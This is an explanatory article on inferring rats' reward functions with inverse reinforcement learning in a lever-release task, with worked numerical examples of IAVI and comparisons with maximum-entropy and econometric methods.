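# Inferring an animal's reward function from its actions and neural recordings, and testing the result against observed lever releases

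## The lever-release task and the idea of an inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. An observer records what the agent does, then computes a reward function under which those actions would be sensible. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Engineers took up IRL mainly for robots and other machines, but neuroscientists now also apply it to animals, often while recording the animals' brain activity. Nobody can look up an animal's true reward function to compare it with the computed one.

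*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the simplest complete examples. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers at the University of Freiburg taught rats to hold a lever and release it on a signal. Their method, also called NeuRL, computes a reward from the rats' lever releases, maps recorded brain activity to that reward, and predicts behaviour from the result.

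### The task and the data

The rat is in a chamber with one lever and a drinking port. It presses the lever and must hold it for 1.6 seconds, then a vibration against its paw cues it to let go. The rat gets sugar water if it releases the lever within 0.6 seconds after the cue, and nothing if it releases earlier or later.

The team trained six rats for 40 sessions over two months. They recorded from two of them, collecting 104 trials and 30 neurons from rat 1 and 184 trials and 33 neurons from rat 2. The electrodes were in the rostral forelimb area (RFA), which helps to plan movements and corresponds to the premotor cortex. Some RFA neurons connect directly to the caudal forelimb area (CFA), which executes movements and corresponds to the primary motor cortex. The researchers used the other four rats in a separate experiment, in which they silenced neurons with light.

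*Mechanisms of Premotor-Motor Cortex Interactions during Goal Directed Behavior* (Alyahyay et al., 2023), by an overlapping team, describes the training more fully. The rats' water was restricted on five days of the week, and their reward was water with 3% sucrose. They heard a click after each correct trial and white noise after each error. After an error, they had to wait at least a second before starting again. This version of the task also had two hold times, 0.6 and 1.6 seconds, in random order, to discourage the rats from timing the release. Eleven trained rats got about 78% of the short trials and 88% of the long ones right, and the distribution of their reaction times had a sharp peak after the cue in both.

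That detail matters for the modelling. With a single hold time of 1.6 seconds, as Kalweit and colleagues describe the task, a rat with a good sense of time could in principle succeed without feeling the vibration, but with two hold times it could not. The task is still in use. According to *From Planning to Action*, an AlphaGalileo press release, the Freiburg researchers published a paper in *Cell Reports* in 2026 on rats that hold a lever, feel a vibration and let go for sugar water.

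### The task as a decision process

Before computing any reward, Kalweit and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines such a process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

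Time from the lever press is divided into 0.2-second bins, each of which is a state. Eight bins lead up to the cue, and the response window spans three more. Two further states, success and failure, end the trial. In every bin the rat can either hold or release the lever (Kalweit and colleagues write "stay" for hold). The transitions are deterministic. Holding leads to the next bin, while releasing leads to failure before the cue and to success in the response window. Once the window has closed, both actions lead to failure.

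This is a drastic simplification, as the paper acknowledges. A state contains only the time since the press, so the model leaves out the rat's thirst, the firmness of its grip and the outcome of the previous trial.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the only actions are holding and releasing, so the policy needs just one number per bin, the probability of releasing. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number assigned to action $a$ in state $s$. Kalweit and colleagues treat it as unknown throughout. In the transition diagram of the workshop version, also titled *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2021), each arrow is labelled with a symbol for a reward, where an ordinary model of the task would have a number.

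An agent in such a process cares about more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

$$R(s_t)=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. At $\gamma=0.5$, a reward one bin away counts half as much as the same reward now. Alyahyay and colleagues set it to 1, so a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. They can do this because every trial ends, which keeps the sum of rewards finite.

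The action value, or Q-value, combines the two considerations. It is the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of what the agent can get afterwards, on the assumption that it goes on to take the best action each time:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Holding in the last bin before the cue may bring no reward in itself and still have a high action value, because it takes the rat into the response window.

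The last ingredient links action values to behaviour. Kalweit and colleagues assume that the rat follows a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its action value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

With only two actions, the formula comes down to a single comparison. The logarithm of the odds of releasing equals the gap between the two action values:

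$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{release}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{hold}\mid s)}=Q(s,\text{release})-Q(s,\text{hold})$$

If releasing and holding are worth the same, the rat releases half the time. If releasing is worth 1.1 more than holding, the rat releases with probability 0.75, and if releasing is worth 2.2 less, with probability 0.10. The rat is more likely to choose the better action, but a small difference in value produces only a mild preference.

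Rats do not release the lever in the same bin on every trial, so a model of their choices needs some randomness. A perfect maximiser would always release in the same bin because, as Rawat and Rust point out, the best policy in a Markov decision process is in general a fixed choice in each state. One explanation for the variation is that the animal tends to choose the better action but sometimes takes the worse one. Economists usually prefer another explanation, that the person choosing is fully consistent but responds to things the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random. Under a standard assumption about those unseen influences, both explanations lead to the softmax formula. Kalweit and colleagues adopt the first, and cite earlier models of human and animal behaviour that did the same. They make this assumption about the rat before they infer any reward from the data.

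### Two ways to count releases

A softmax policy gives the chance of release in a bin for a rat that is still holding the lever when the bin begins, whereas a histogram of release times shows how many releases fell in each bin across all trials. Suppose a rat completes 100 trials of a shortened task with four bins. Bins 1 and 2 come before the cue, bins 3 and 4 form the response window, and a rat that holds through bin 4 is late.

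| Bin | Phase | Trials still holding at the start | Releases | Release distribution | Release probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before the cue | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | before the cue | 90 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | response window | 72 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 4 | response window | 18 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Late | after the window | 9 | – | 0.09 | – |

The release distribution is the share of all 100 trials in which the rat lets go in a given bin, with the late trials as a remainder. The release probability, which statisticians call the hazard, is the same count divided by the number of trials in which the rat is still holding at the start of that bin. Bins 1 and 4 have nearly the same number of releases, 10 and 9, but a rat still holding at bin 4 is five times as likely to let go there as it was in bin 1. Few trials reach bin 4, so its bar in the histogram is short even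 though the release probability is high.

The release probabilities and the distribution of releases across bins each determine the other. The share of trials with a release in a given bin is the chance of holding through every earlier bin times the chance of then releasing in that bin. For bin 3 that is $0.90\times0.80\times0.75=0.54$. An error in an early bin's release probability therefore changes the share of trials in every later bin.

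The release probabilities also differ in how well the data support them. The 0.10 in bin 1 comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of about 0.03, while the 0.50 in bin 4 comes from 18 trials and has a standard error of about 0.12. The 104 trials from rat 1 are spread over more and shorter bins, so the estimates for the late part of the response window will be the least certain.

### Why the sugar water does not explain the releases

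The obvious reward function for this experiment assigns some positive value $k$ to a release in bin 3 or bin 4, for the sugar water, and zero to everything else. From this we can calculate how a rat would behave if it chose actions by softmax and didn't discount future rewards.

In bin 4, releasing is worth $k$ and holding is worth nothing, because the window is about to close. In bin 3, releasing and holding are both worth $k$, since the rat can still collect its drink one bin later, so it would release exactly half the time whatever the value of $k$. In bins 1 and 2, releasing is worth nothing and holding is worth $k$, so both bins must have the same release probability. Choosing $k=2.2$ to match the 0.10 in bin 1 gives predictions of 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The imaginary rat's actual release probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.50.

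Neither a different $k$ nor a discount factor below 1 helps. Discounting would correctly favour an immediate release in bin 3. But the 0.50 in bin 4 requires $k=0$, and a rat with $k=0$ would release half the time in every bin.

So either something besides the sugar water motivates this rat, or it does not choose by a softmax over action values. Researchers who use IRL assume the first. They keep the choice rule fixed and look for a reward function that fits the rat's choices.

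Many things could affect a real rat's reward. Holding a lever may be tiring, and white noise and the enforced pause after an error may be unpleasant. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write that all rewards are ultimately internal, although the classic picture treats reward as something external that the experimenter controls, such as a chunk of food. They add that an animal has many drives at once and that some rewards lose their appeal as the animal gets more of them. For example, a thirsty rat presumably wants later drops of water less than the first ones.

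### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), when Stuart Russell introduced the idea, he mentioned models of human and animal behaviour as a possible use because such models are hard to specify by hand.

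Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One use they listed was finding "the reward function being optimized by a natural system". They characterised the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that it is large. To choose one, they looked for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes this as maximising the margin between the best action and the next best in each state, which can be done with standard linear programming.

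Their method assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is a poor assumption for a rat. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for imperfect behaviour. Among all the probability distributions over behaviour that match the demonstrations on chosen summary measures, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the evidence. The probability of a behaviour then grows exponentially with its reward, so poor behaviour is less likely but still possible. The softmax policy in the rat study is a related idea, although Kalweit and colleagues compute their reward more directly, using inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), which turns action probabilities into rewards without a search.

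Economists had meanwhile built a parallel field, dynamic discrete choice, with much the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust give an example of why it is useful to infer preferences even when behaviour has already been described. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to compute how the same people would act under other tax rates.

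The same reasoning applies to a rat. A table of release probabilities describes the releases well, but it has no entries for bins the rat has never reached, and small changes to the task may make the old entries useless. A reward function might still apply with a longer response window or a later cue, but only if the researchers have found the right one among the many that fit.

IRL also appeals to neuroscientists because it does not require the experimenter to supply a reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to mice that wander freely around an arena with no food or drink to earn, and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes how to recover internal rewards that change over time. Some AI safety researchers want to infer the brain's own objectives from behaviour and neural recordings and use them to design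 safer AI systems. Mineault and colleagues discuss IRL as one way to do this, but warn that the inference is ill-posed and depends on assumptions about how rational the agent is.

### Three things called reward

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "reward" itself, which can refer to three quite different things.

One is the sugar water. The experimenter chooses it and delivers it, and anyone can see whether the rat got it.

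Another is a signal in the rat's brain. The best-known candidate is the activity of neurons that release dopamine. As Mineault and colleagues explain, these neurons respond to the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. A drop of sugar water that the rat fully expects may therefore cause little change in their firing, even though the rat still works for it. Inferring the reward itself from such recordings requires a further calculation, with its own assumptions.

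The third is the inferred reward, the set of numbers that an IRL method returns for each state and action. Its units come from the softmax formula, where only differences in action value affect behaviour. A reward of 2 therefore does not correspond to a physical amount, such as two drops of liquid, and a negative reward does not necessarily mean that the rat found something unpleasant.

The inferred reward and the brain signal are different things, so researchers can test whether they agree. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares them in the freely moving mice. Methods that infer a single fixed number for each state and action gave rewards that correlated moderately with the recorded dopamine. The correlation was highest for a method that infers a skewed distribution of rewards. These correlations are evidence of a connection only because nothing in the definition of an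 inferred reward guarantees them.

Kalweit and colleagues call their inferred numbers the rat's "intrinsic reward", though elsewhere in machine learning that phrase usually means a bonus for curiosity. They conclude that the method finds the animal's "true underlying immediate scalar reward function". A year later, Alyahyay and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, more cautiously use the model to estimate long-term reward "without assuming a similar mechanism in the rodent's brain". The cautious description fits the procedure better, because the calculation starts from the times at which a rat released a lever and a rule about how rats choose, and uses neither the amount of sugar water nor any measurement of dopamine.

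## Computing a reward from the recorded releases

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) introduced IAVI and tested it on a simulated grid map, two years before the rat study. For the lever task, the only data IAVI needs from the rat is the release probability in each bin. The researchers must choose everything else before they compute the rewards: the list of states, the transitions, the discount factor and the value of the end of a trial. Each choice can change the resulting rewards.

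### Choices before the computation

Alyahyay and colleagues counted a release once the lever had moved at least 2 mm sideways, and they recorded behaviour 100 times a second. The model uses 0.2-second bins, the widest that divide both the 1.6-second hold and the 0.6-second response window evenly. With 0.25-second bins, the cue would come partway through a bin, so releases just before it, which are errors, would be grouped with releases just after it, which earn sugar water. Narrower bins can avoid this, but each would contain fewer releases.

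Bin width also affects the rewards directly. Suppose a rat releases the lever with probability 0.10 in some bin, and the bin is then cut in half. If the release probability is the same in both halves, it is about 0.051 in each, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.90, the probability that the rat holds on through both. The log-odds of release drop from −2.2 to −2.9, although the rat's behavior has not changed. Inferred rewards are therefore comparable only between analyses that use the same bins.

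Another choice is whether the state records that the cue has come. With a single hold time, the time since the press already contains this information. With hold times of 0.6 and 1.6 seconds in random order, it does not, because 0.7 seconds after the press the lever has vibrated on only about half of the trials. If a rat released with probability 0.75 after the vibration and 0.05 without it, a model based only on time would average these to 0.40, which matches neither case. Alyahyay and colleagues include states such as "before cue", "cue" and "after cue" for this part of the trial. They also keep the transitions deterministic, which suits a single hold time but leaves out the rat's uncertainty about when the cue will come.

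A state could also include what happened on earlier trials. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) tried this with nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. Each state listed the mouse's recent choices and whether they had been correct. Predictions of held-out trials were best with three trials of history and got worse with more. Each extra trial quadruples the number of states, so there is less data for each one.

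The calculation also needs end states, which are success and failure, and the simplest choice is to give both a value of 0. Whatever the sugar water is worth to the rat then has to appear in the reward for the release that earns it. If success had a value of 1 instead, the computed rewards for releasing in the response window would be lower, because the end state would already include part of the drink's value. A rat that holds the lever through the whole window has failed whatever it does next, so late trials can end when the window closes. The model then leaves out the time of the eventual release.

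The discount factor is harder to justify from the data. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers often assume they know it. Alyahyay and colleagues' choice of 1 is simple, and the trials last only about two seconds, but nobody measured how much their rats cared about a delay of 0.2 seconds.

Finally, some bins may contain no releases. If rat 1 made as few errors as the rats in the 2023 study did on long trials, about 12 of its 104 trials would be errors. These would be spread across the eight bins before the cue and the late trials, so one or two bins could well be empty. The estimated probability of a release in an empty bin is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the calculation fails there. Kalweit and colleagues (2020) suggest adding a small constant, ε, to any probability equal to 0. In a neural-network variant of the method, they clip the log-probabilities and update only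 actions whose estimated probability is above ε.

### From release probabilities to rewards

IAVI starts from the softmax policy. When we compare the log-probabilities of two actions, the sum in the formula's denominator cancels:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

The left side comes from the data, so the data give the differences between action values.

If $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $V$ is the value of a state, the action value is

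$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V(s_a),\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This is the hard backup, in which the value of a state is the value of its best action. Substituting it into the first equation and moving the future values to the other side gives

$$r(s,a)-r(s,b)=\eta_a-\eta_b,\qquad \eta_a=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s_a)$$

Each $\eta$ is the log-probability of an action minus the future reward expected to follow it. If an animal often chooses an action that leads to little later reward, the action itself must be rewarding.

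With $n$ actions available, Kalweit and colleagues average this relation over all the alternatives to action $a$:

$$r(s,a)=\eta_a+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\bigl(r(s,b)-\eta_b\bigr)$$

Each action gives one such equation, so each state has its own system of $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknown rewards.

For the lever task this becomes much simpler. Releasing ends the trial, and the end of the trial has a value of 0. Holding leads to the next bin. The whole method then comes down to one line per bin:

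$$r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=\log\frac{\pi(\text{release})}{\pi(\text{hold})}+\gamma V(\text{next bin})$$

A rat that releases the lever gives up the value of the next bin. If it often releases anyway, the reward for releasing must make up for that loss, so the value of the next bin has a plus sign.

The equation contains the value of the next bin, which depends on rewards that are also unknown, so it has to be solved backwards from the last bin. Both actions there end the trial, so the future values are 0 and the equation can be solved directly. The solution gives the value of the last bin, which is then used to solve the equation for the bin before it, and so on back to the lever press. Kalweit and colleagues call this reverse topological order, meaning that they treat a state only after every state that can follow it. Time in the lever task runs only forwards, so one pass is enough.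 In a task where the animal can return to an earlier state, such as a maze, they repeat the calculation until the rewards stop changing.

The 2020 paper's equation and Zhu and colleagues' equation agree when transitions are deterministic but can differ when they are random. The 2020 paper's equation averages each action's value over the possible next states and then picks the best action, whereas Zhu and colleagues pick the best action in each possible next state and then average. Suppose the vibration comes half the time, and the right action, which depends on whether it came, is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Averaging first makes each action worth 0.5, so the next state is worth 0.5, while picking first makes it worth 1. Zhu and colleagues' equation is correct for a rat that feels the vibration before it chooses.

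### The number that each state leaves open

Each bin has two unknown rewards, but the equation above determines only the difference between them, $d$. The full system's second equation, $r(\text{hold})-r(\text{release})=-d$, adds no information because it is the first, $r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=d$, with the signs reversed.

Kalweit and colleagues prove the general version of this in an appendix. They show that the system for $n$ actions has rank $n-1$, meaning that only $n-1$ of its equations are independent. They wanted to show that a solution always exists. The right-hand sides of the equations add up to zero, so adding them as an extra column doesn't change the rank, and by the Rouché–Capelli theorem the system has at least one solution. Because it has $n$ unknowns and rank $n-1$, it has infinitely many solutions. Adding the same number to the reward for every action in a state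 doesn't change the differences between those rewards, so the equations for that state still hold.

This is hard to reconcile with a claim in the same paper. Kalweit and colleagues write that if the data come from a softmax over optimal action values, IAVI can "recover the true reward function of the MDP [Markov decision process] in closed-form". IAVI can recover a reward function that produces the observed choices exactly, but finding the animal's own rewards would take one further fact about each state, which the release probabilities do not contain.

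In practice the software fills the gap. Both the 2020 paper and *NeuRL* recommend solving the system by least squares, which means finding the rewards that leave the smallest total squared error in the equations. Here every solution leaves an error of exactly zero, so this criterion doesn't choose between them. Standard routines for such cases return the smallest solution, the one whose rewards have the lowest sum of squares. It is

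$$r(s,a)=\eta_a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\eta_b$$

The routine subtracts the average reward across actions in each state, so the rewards in that state add up to zero. With two actions, releasing gets $+d/2$ and holding gets $-d/2$, where $d$ is the reward for releasing minus the reward for holding.

The even split comes from the algorithm rather than from anything about the rat, and a different algorithm could divide the gap differently. Kalweit and colleagues also describe a variant that learns from one observation at a time and updates only the reward of the action the animal just took. Starting from zero, this variant would assign most of the gap to the more frequent action. In a bin where the rat holds nine times out of ten, holding would get roughly nine tenths of the gap instead of half.

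### The 100-trial example, bin by bin

The imaginary rat from the 100-trial example released the lever with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.50. The calculation below uses a discount factor of 1, the hard backup, a value of 0 for the end of the trial, and the zero-sum split.

**Bin 4.** The rat releases half the time, so the log-odds are 0. Nothing follows either action.

$$r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=0+0=0$$

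Both rewards are 0, both action values are 0, and the bin has a value of 0.

**Bin 3.** The odds of release are 0.75 to 0.25, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.099.

$$r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=1.099+0=1.099$$

The reward is 0.549 for releasing and −0.549 for holding. The action values are $Q(\text{release})=0.549$ and $Q(\text{hold})=-0.549+0=-0.549$. The value of bin 3 is the larger of these, 0.549.

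**Bin 2.** The odds are 0.20 to 0.80, and the logarithm of 0.25 is −1.386.

$$r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=-1.386+0.549=-0.837$$

The reward is −0.418 for releasing and 0.418 for holding. The action values are $Q(\text{release})=-0.418$ and $Q(\text{hold})=0.418+0.549=0.968$ (the last digit reflects rounding), so the value of bin 2 is 0.968.

**Bin 1.** The odds are 0.10 to 0.90, and the logarithm of one ninth is −2.197.

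$$r(\text{release})-r(\text{hold})=-2.197+0.968=-1.229$$

Releasing gets −0.615 and holding gets 0.615. The action values are $Q(\text{release})=-0.615$ and $Q(\text{hold})=0.615+0.968=1.583$.

The rewards for releasing are thus −0.615, −0.418, 0.549 and 0, and the rewards for holding are the same numbers with opposite signs. The gap between the two action values equals the log-odds of release in every bin, as the softmax formula requires, so these rewards reproduce the releases exactly.

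These values partly reflect assumptions in the calculation. A release earns the same drink in bins 3 and 4, yet the inferred reward is 0.549 in bin 3 and 0 in bin 4. The zero arises because the rat let go on half of the occasions when it was still holding at bin 4, and the calculation assigns no value to anything afterwards. It doesn't mean that the rat has lost interest in sugar water. Likewise, the size of the 0.615 reward for holding in bin 1 depends on the decision to split the gap evenly, so it needn't mean that the rat enjoys holding the lever.

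The table shows how the rewards for releasing vary with the discount factor and with small changes to the data. The last two columns show the results if the rat had never released in bin 2 on the 90 trials that reached it and the release probabilities in the other bins were unchanged.

| Bin | Discount 1 | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0 | 11 releases in bin 4 instead of 9 | None in bin 2, ε = 0.001 | None in bin 2, ε = 0.000001 |
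|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.615 | −0.891 | −1.099 | −0.586 | 0.766 | 2.493 |
| 2 | −0.418 | −0.556 | −0.693 | −0.362 | −3.179 | −6.633 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.662 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0, future value has no effect and each reward is half the log-odds. A higher discount factor raises the rewards for early releases, because they must be large enough to account for the rat sometimes giving up a valuable future. The rewards for bins 3 and 4 do not change in this example because the value of bin 4 is 0.

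The column with 11 releases in bin 4 shows how chance can affect the computed rewards. Two more releases out of 18 is well within the sampling error for that bin, yet the reward there rises by 0.226. The change passes back to earlier bins, halving at each step because of the zero-sum split. Two fewer releases in bin 4 would raise the rewards for releasing in bins 1 to 3 by exactly the same amounts. The hard backup values a bin by its better action, so any departure from an even choice in bin 4, in either direction, raises that bin's value.

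The empty bin causes far more trouble. When ε shrinks from a thousandth to a millionth, the reward for releasing in bin 2 falls from −3.2 to −6.6, although the data are the same. The reward for releasing in bin 1, where the rat still let go on 10 trials out of 100, was originally negative but is now positive, and it grows as ε shrinks. This happens because the extreme penalty for releasing in bin 2 comes with an equally extreme reward for holding there, which makes bin 2 very valuable to reach. Releasing in bin 1 gives up that value, so the method has to assign it a positive reward to account for the trials on which the rat released there.

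Ninety trials are too few to justify such extreme numbers, because a rat with a true release probability of 0.03 in bin 2 would go 90 trials without a release about 6% of the time. A common statistical remedy is to add half a release and half a hold to the counts, which gives log-odds of about −5.2. The size of this correction depends on the number of trials. Another remedy is to merge neighbouring bins. Researchers who publish rewards computed from sparse data should also report how they handled zero counts.

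### A test with known rewards

Since nobody knows a rat's true rewards, Kalweit and colleagues tested IAVI on a simulated agent whose rewards they had set. They used Objectworld, a standard benchmark at the time, with 50 coloured objects scattered over a map of 32 by 32 cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, but 30% of the time it goes in a random direction instead. Being near objects of some colours brings a positive or negative reward, while other colours are distractors.

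The measure was the expected value difference, which is the true policy's return minus the learned policy's return, both calculated under the true rewards. A score of 0 means that the learned policy is as good as the true one. The baselines were maximum-entropy IRL and a faster approximation of it, which takes only one step towards solving the decision process each time it adjusts the rewards.

| Method | Expected value difference | Running time |
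|---|---|---|
| IAVI | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| IAVI variant that learns from single observations | 1.47 | 21 minutes |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 11.58 | 8.1 hours |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, single-step version | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The single-step version was slower overall because it needed many more rounds. These 2020 results came from conditions that suited IAVI. The data had 1.7 million moves, more than 1,600 per cell, and their action frequencies exactly matched a softmax over optimal action values, as IAVI assumes. When Kalweit and colleagues used an agent that always took the best action, IAVI still did better, but by a smaller margin (0.22 against 2.8 and 2.96).

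The ranking changed when there was little data. Kalweit and colleagues also tested a version of maximum-entropy IRL that uses a neural network. It did very well with 8 to 256 demonstrations of eight moves each, and IAVI overtook it only with more than 256. A neural network can learn that two cells near the same kind of object are alike, whereas IAVI estimates each cell separately and so has little data for cells the agent has rarely visited.

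Rats 1 and 2 completed 104 and 184 trials, fewer than the 256 demonstrations in Objectworld, but this is less worrying because the lever task yields more observations per state. The Objectworld demonstrations amount to about two moves per cell. The lever task has only eleven bins before the trial ends, and the rat passes through most of them on nearly every trial, so most bins have dozens of observations. The data are weakest for the late bins, which few trials reach, and the early bins, which have almost no releases.

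The benchmark also does not test the open number, because expected value difference measures how good the learned policy is, and rewards that differ from the true ones can still produce a good policy.

Zhu and colleagues later compared IAVI with a close relative of maximum-entropy IRL on a 5 by 5 grid, where the simulated agent sometimes gave up on its goal and turned back. IAVI predicted held-out moves better, even when each method was limited to a single reward function. They suggest this is probably because IAVI solves equations exactly instead of searching for an answer. Another possible reason is that IAVI is more flexible, since it gives every action in every cell its own reward, while the other method's rewards depend only on location.

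### Other ways to estimate a reward

Maximum-entropy IRL works from rewards to behavior, the opposite direction from IAVI. It starts with a guess at the rewards, computes how an agent with those rewards would behave, and adjusts the guess until the agent visits each state about as often as the animal did. Each adjustment requires solving the decision process again, which explains the eight hours on Objectworld. The problem here has only eleven bins, so speed is no reason to prefer either method.

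Maximum-entropy IRL has its own advantage when data are sparse. Its rewards are usually a weighted sum of features, and a researcher could use a single feature for any release before the cue. All eight early bins would then contribute to one estimate, so a bin could be empty as long as some of the others had a few releases. This requires assuming that the rat dislikes all early releases equally.

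The two methods also value the future differently. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the soft backup, in which the value of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its action values:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The soft backup is always higher than the best action value. In bin 4 of the example, where both action values are 0, the hard backup gives 0 and the soft backup gives $\log 2$, or 0.693. Kalweit and colleagues describe their version as an approximation that accounts for the randomness of the agent's choices only one step at a time.

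A search for the best-fitting rewards can get stuck at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of misfit, is a convex function of the rewards if transitions are deterministic and the agent uses the soft backup. A convex function has no such sticking points, so a search that keeps going downhill will approach the best fit. The paper also gives an example with random transitions where convexity fails. A lever task with one hold time therefore has this guarantee, but a model that includes a randomly timed cue may not.

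In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) revised Ng and Russell's original method from 2000 with reproducibility in mind. They argue that if two laboratories can run the same search on the same data and get different rewards, every later analysis that relies on those rewards is in doubt. Their version favours rewards that are zero in most states, and standard software solves it directly. On a 16 by 16 grid, it took 1.65 seconds, and the best actions under the recovered rewards matched the true best actions in 94% of cells.

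For the rat, though, this method discards most of the evidence because it assumes one correct action in each state. It would reduce the 100-trial example to "hold, hold, release" and a tie in bin 4, losing the difference between releasing 10% and 20% of the time. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker also warn that when an animal's actions conflict, the program is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They deal with this by splitting the record into stretches with different goals.

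In 1993, long before IAVI, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the same first step, computing differences in action values from the log-odds of choices. Until then, as Rawat and Rust explain, the standard approach was to solve the whole decision process again for each candidate set of preferences. Hotz and Miller's method avoids this by estimating the choice probabilities from the data first. Noise in those estimates carries over into the preferences, which makes the method less precise than the older approach when the reward has only a few parameters. This drawback disappears when every bin has its own free reward, as in IAVI, because the best-fitting release probabilities are then the observed ones.

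*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that maximum-entropy IRL and the economists' models reduce to the same equations, with a softmax policy and a soft backup. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) builds on this equivalence to develop statistical inference for quantities that depend on the reward, such as how well a given policy would do. It also notes that with a discount factor of 0 the model becomes an ordinary logit, the standard statistical model for a one-off choice. The discount 0 column in the table above is an example.

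Economists usually fill in the open number differently from a least-squares routine. They pick one action in each state, the anchor, and assume that they know its reward. For the lever task, holding is the natural anchor, with a reward of 0. Using the soft backup and a discount factor of 1, we can work backwards through the same 100 trials. The value of a bin is now the action value of holding minus the log-probability of holding:

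$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bin 4:}\quad & Q(\text{hold})=0, & r(\text{release})&=0+0=0, & V&=0+0.693=0.693\\
\text{Bin 3:}\quad & Q(\text{hold})=0.693, & r(\text{release})&=0.693+1.099=1.792, & V&=0.693+1.386=2.079\\
\text{Bin 2:}\quad & Q(\text{hold})=2.079, & r(\text{release})&=2.079-1.386=0.693, & V&=2.079+0.223=2.303\\
\text{Bin 1:}\quad & Q(\text{hold})=2.303, & r(\text{release})&=2.303-2.197=0.105 & &
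\end{aligned}$$

Each of these rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of releases in the bin to late trials. Bin 3 has 54 releases and 9 late trials, so its reward is ln 6, or 1.792. The anchor and the soft backup reduce the sequence of choices to a single choice of when to release the lever, with being late as the baseline.

The economists' version also implies different preferences for the rat than IAVI does. In bins 1 and 2, where letting go forfeits the drink, IAVI's zero-sum rewards make releasing unpleasant, at −0.615 and −0.418, while the economists' version makes it mildly pleasant, at 0.105 and 0.693. Both sets of rewards come from the same 100 trials, and each reproduces them exactly when used with its own backup. Rawat and Rust caution that if the assumed reward for the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even if the fit is perfect.

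## Checking that the reward reproduces the release distribution

An agent that acts on the inferred reward should release the lever when the rat did. Researchers can check this by solving the decision process forwards with that reward and comparing the resulting release distribution with the recorded one. If the reward comes from IAVI, the two distributions have to match whatever the rat did, so a match shows that the software works but gives no evidence about what the rat wanted.

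### Running the reward forwards

The calculation first derives the action values from the rewards, working back from the last bin as before. The softmax then converts the two action values in each bin into a release probability. In bin 2 of the 100-trial example, the action value is −0.418 for releasing and 0.968 for holding. Their exponentials are 0.658 and 2.633, so the release probability is 0.658 / (0.658 + 2.633), or 0.20, as in the data.

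The last step turns release probabilities back into shares of all trials. If $p_t$ is the release probability in bin $t$, the share for that bin is

$$P(t)=p_t\prod_{u<t}(1-p_u)$$

and the late trials make up the rest. In the example, this returns the recorded shares.

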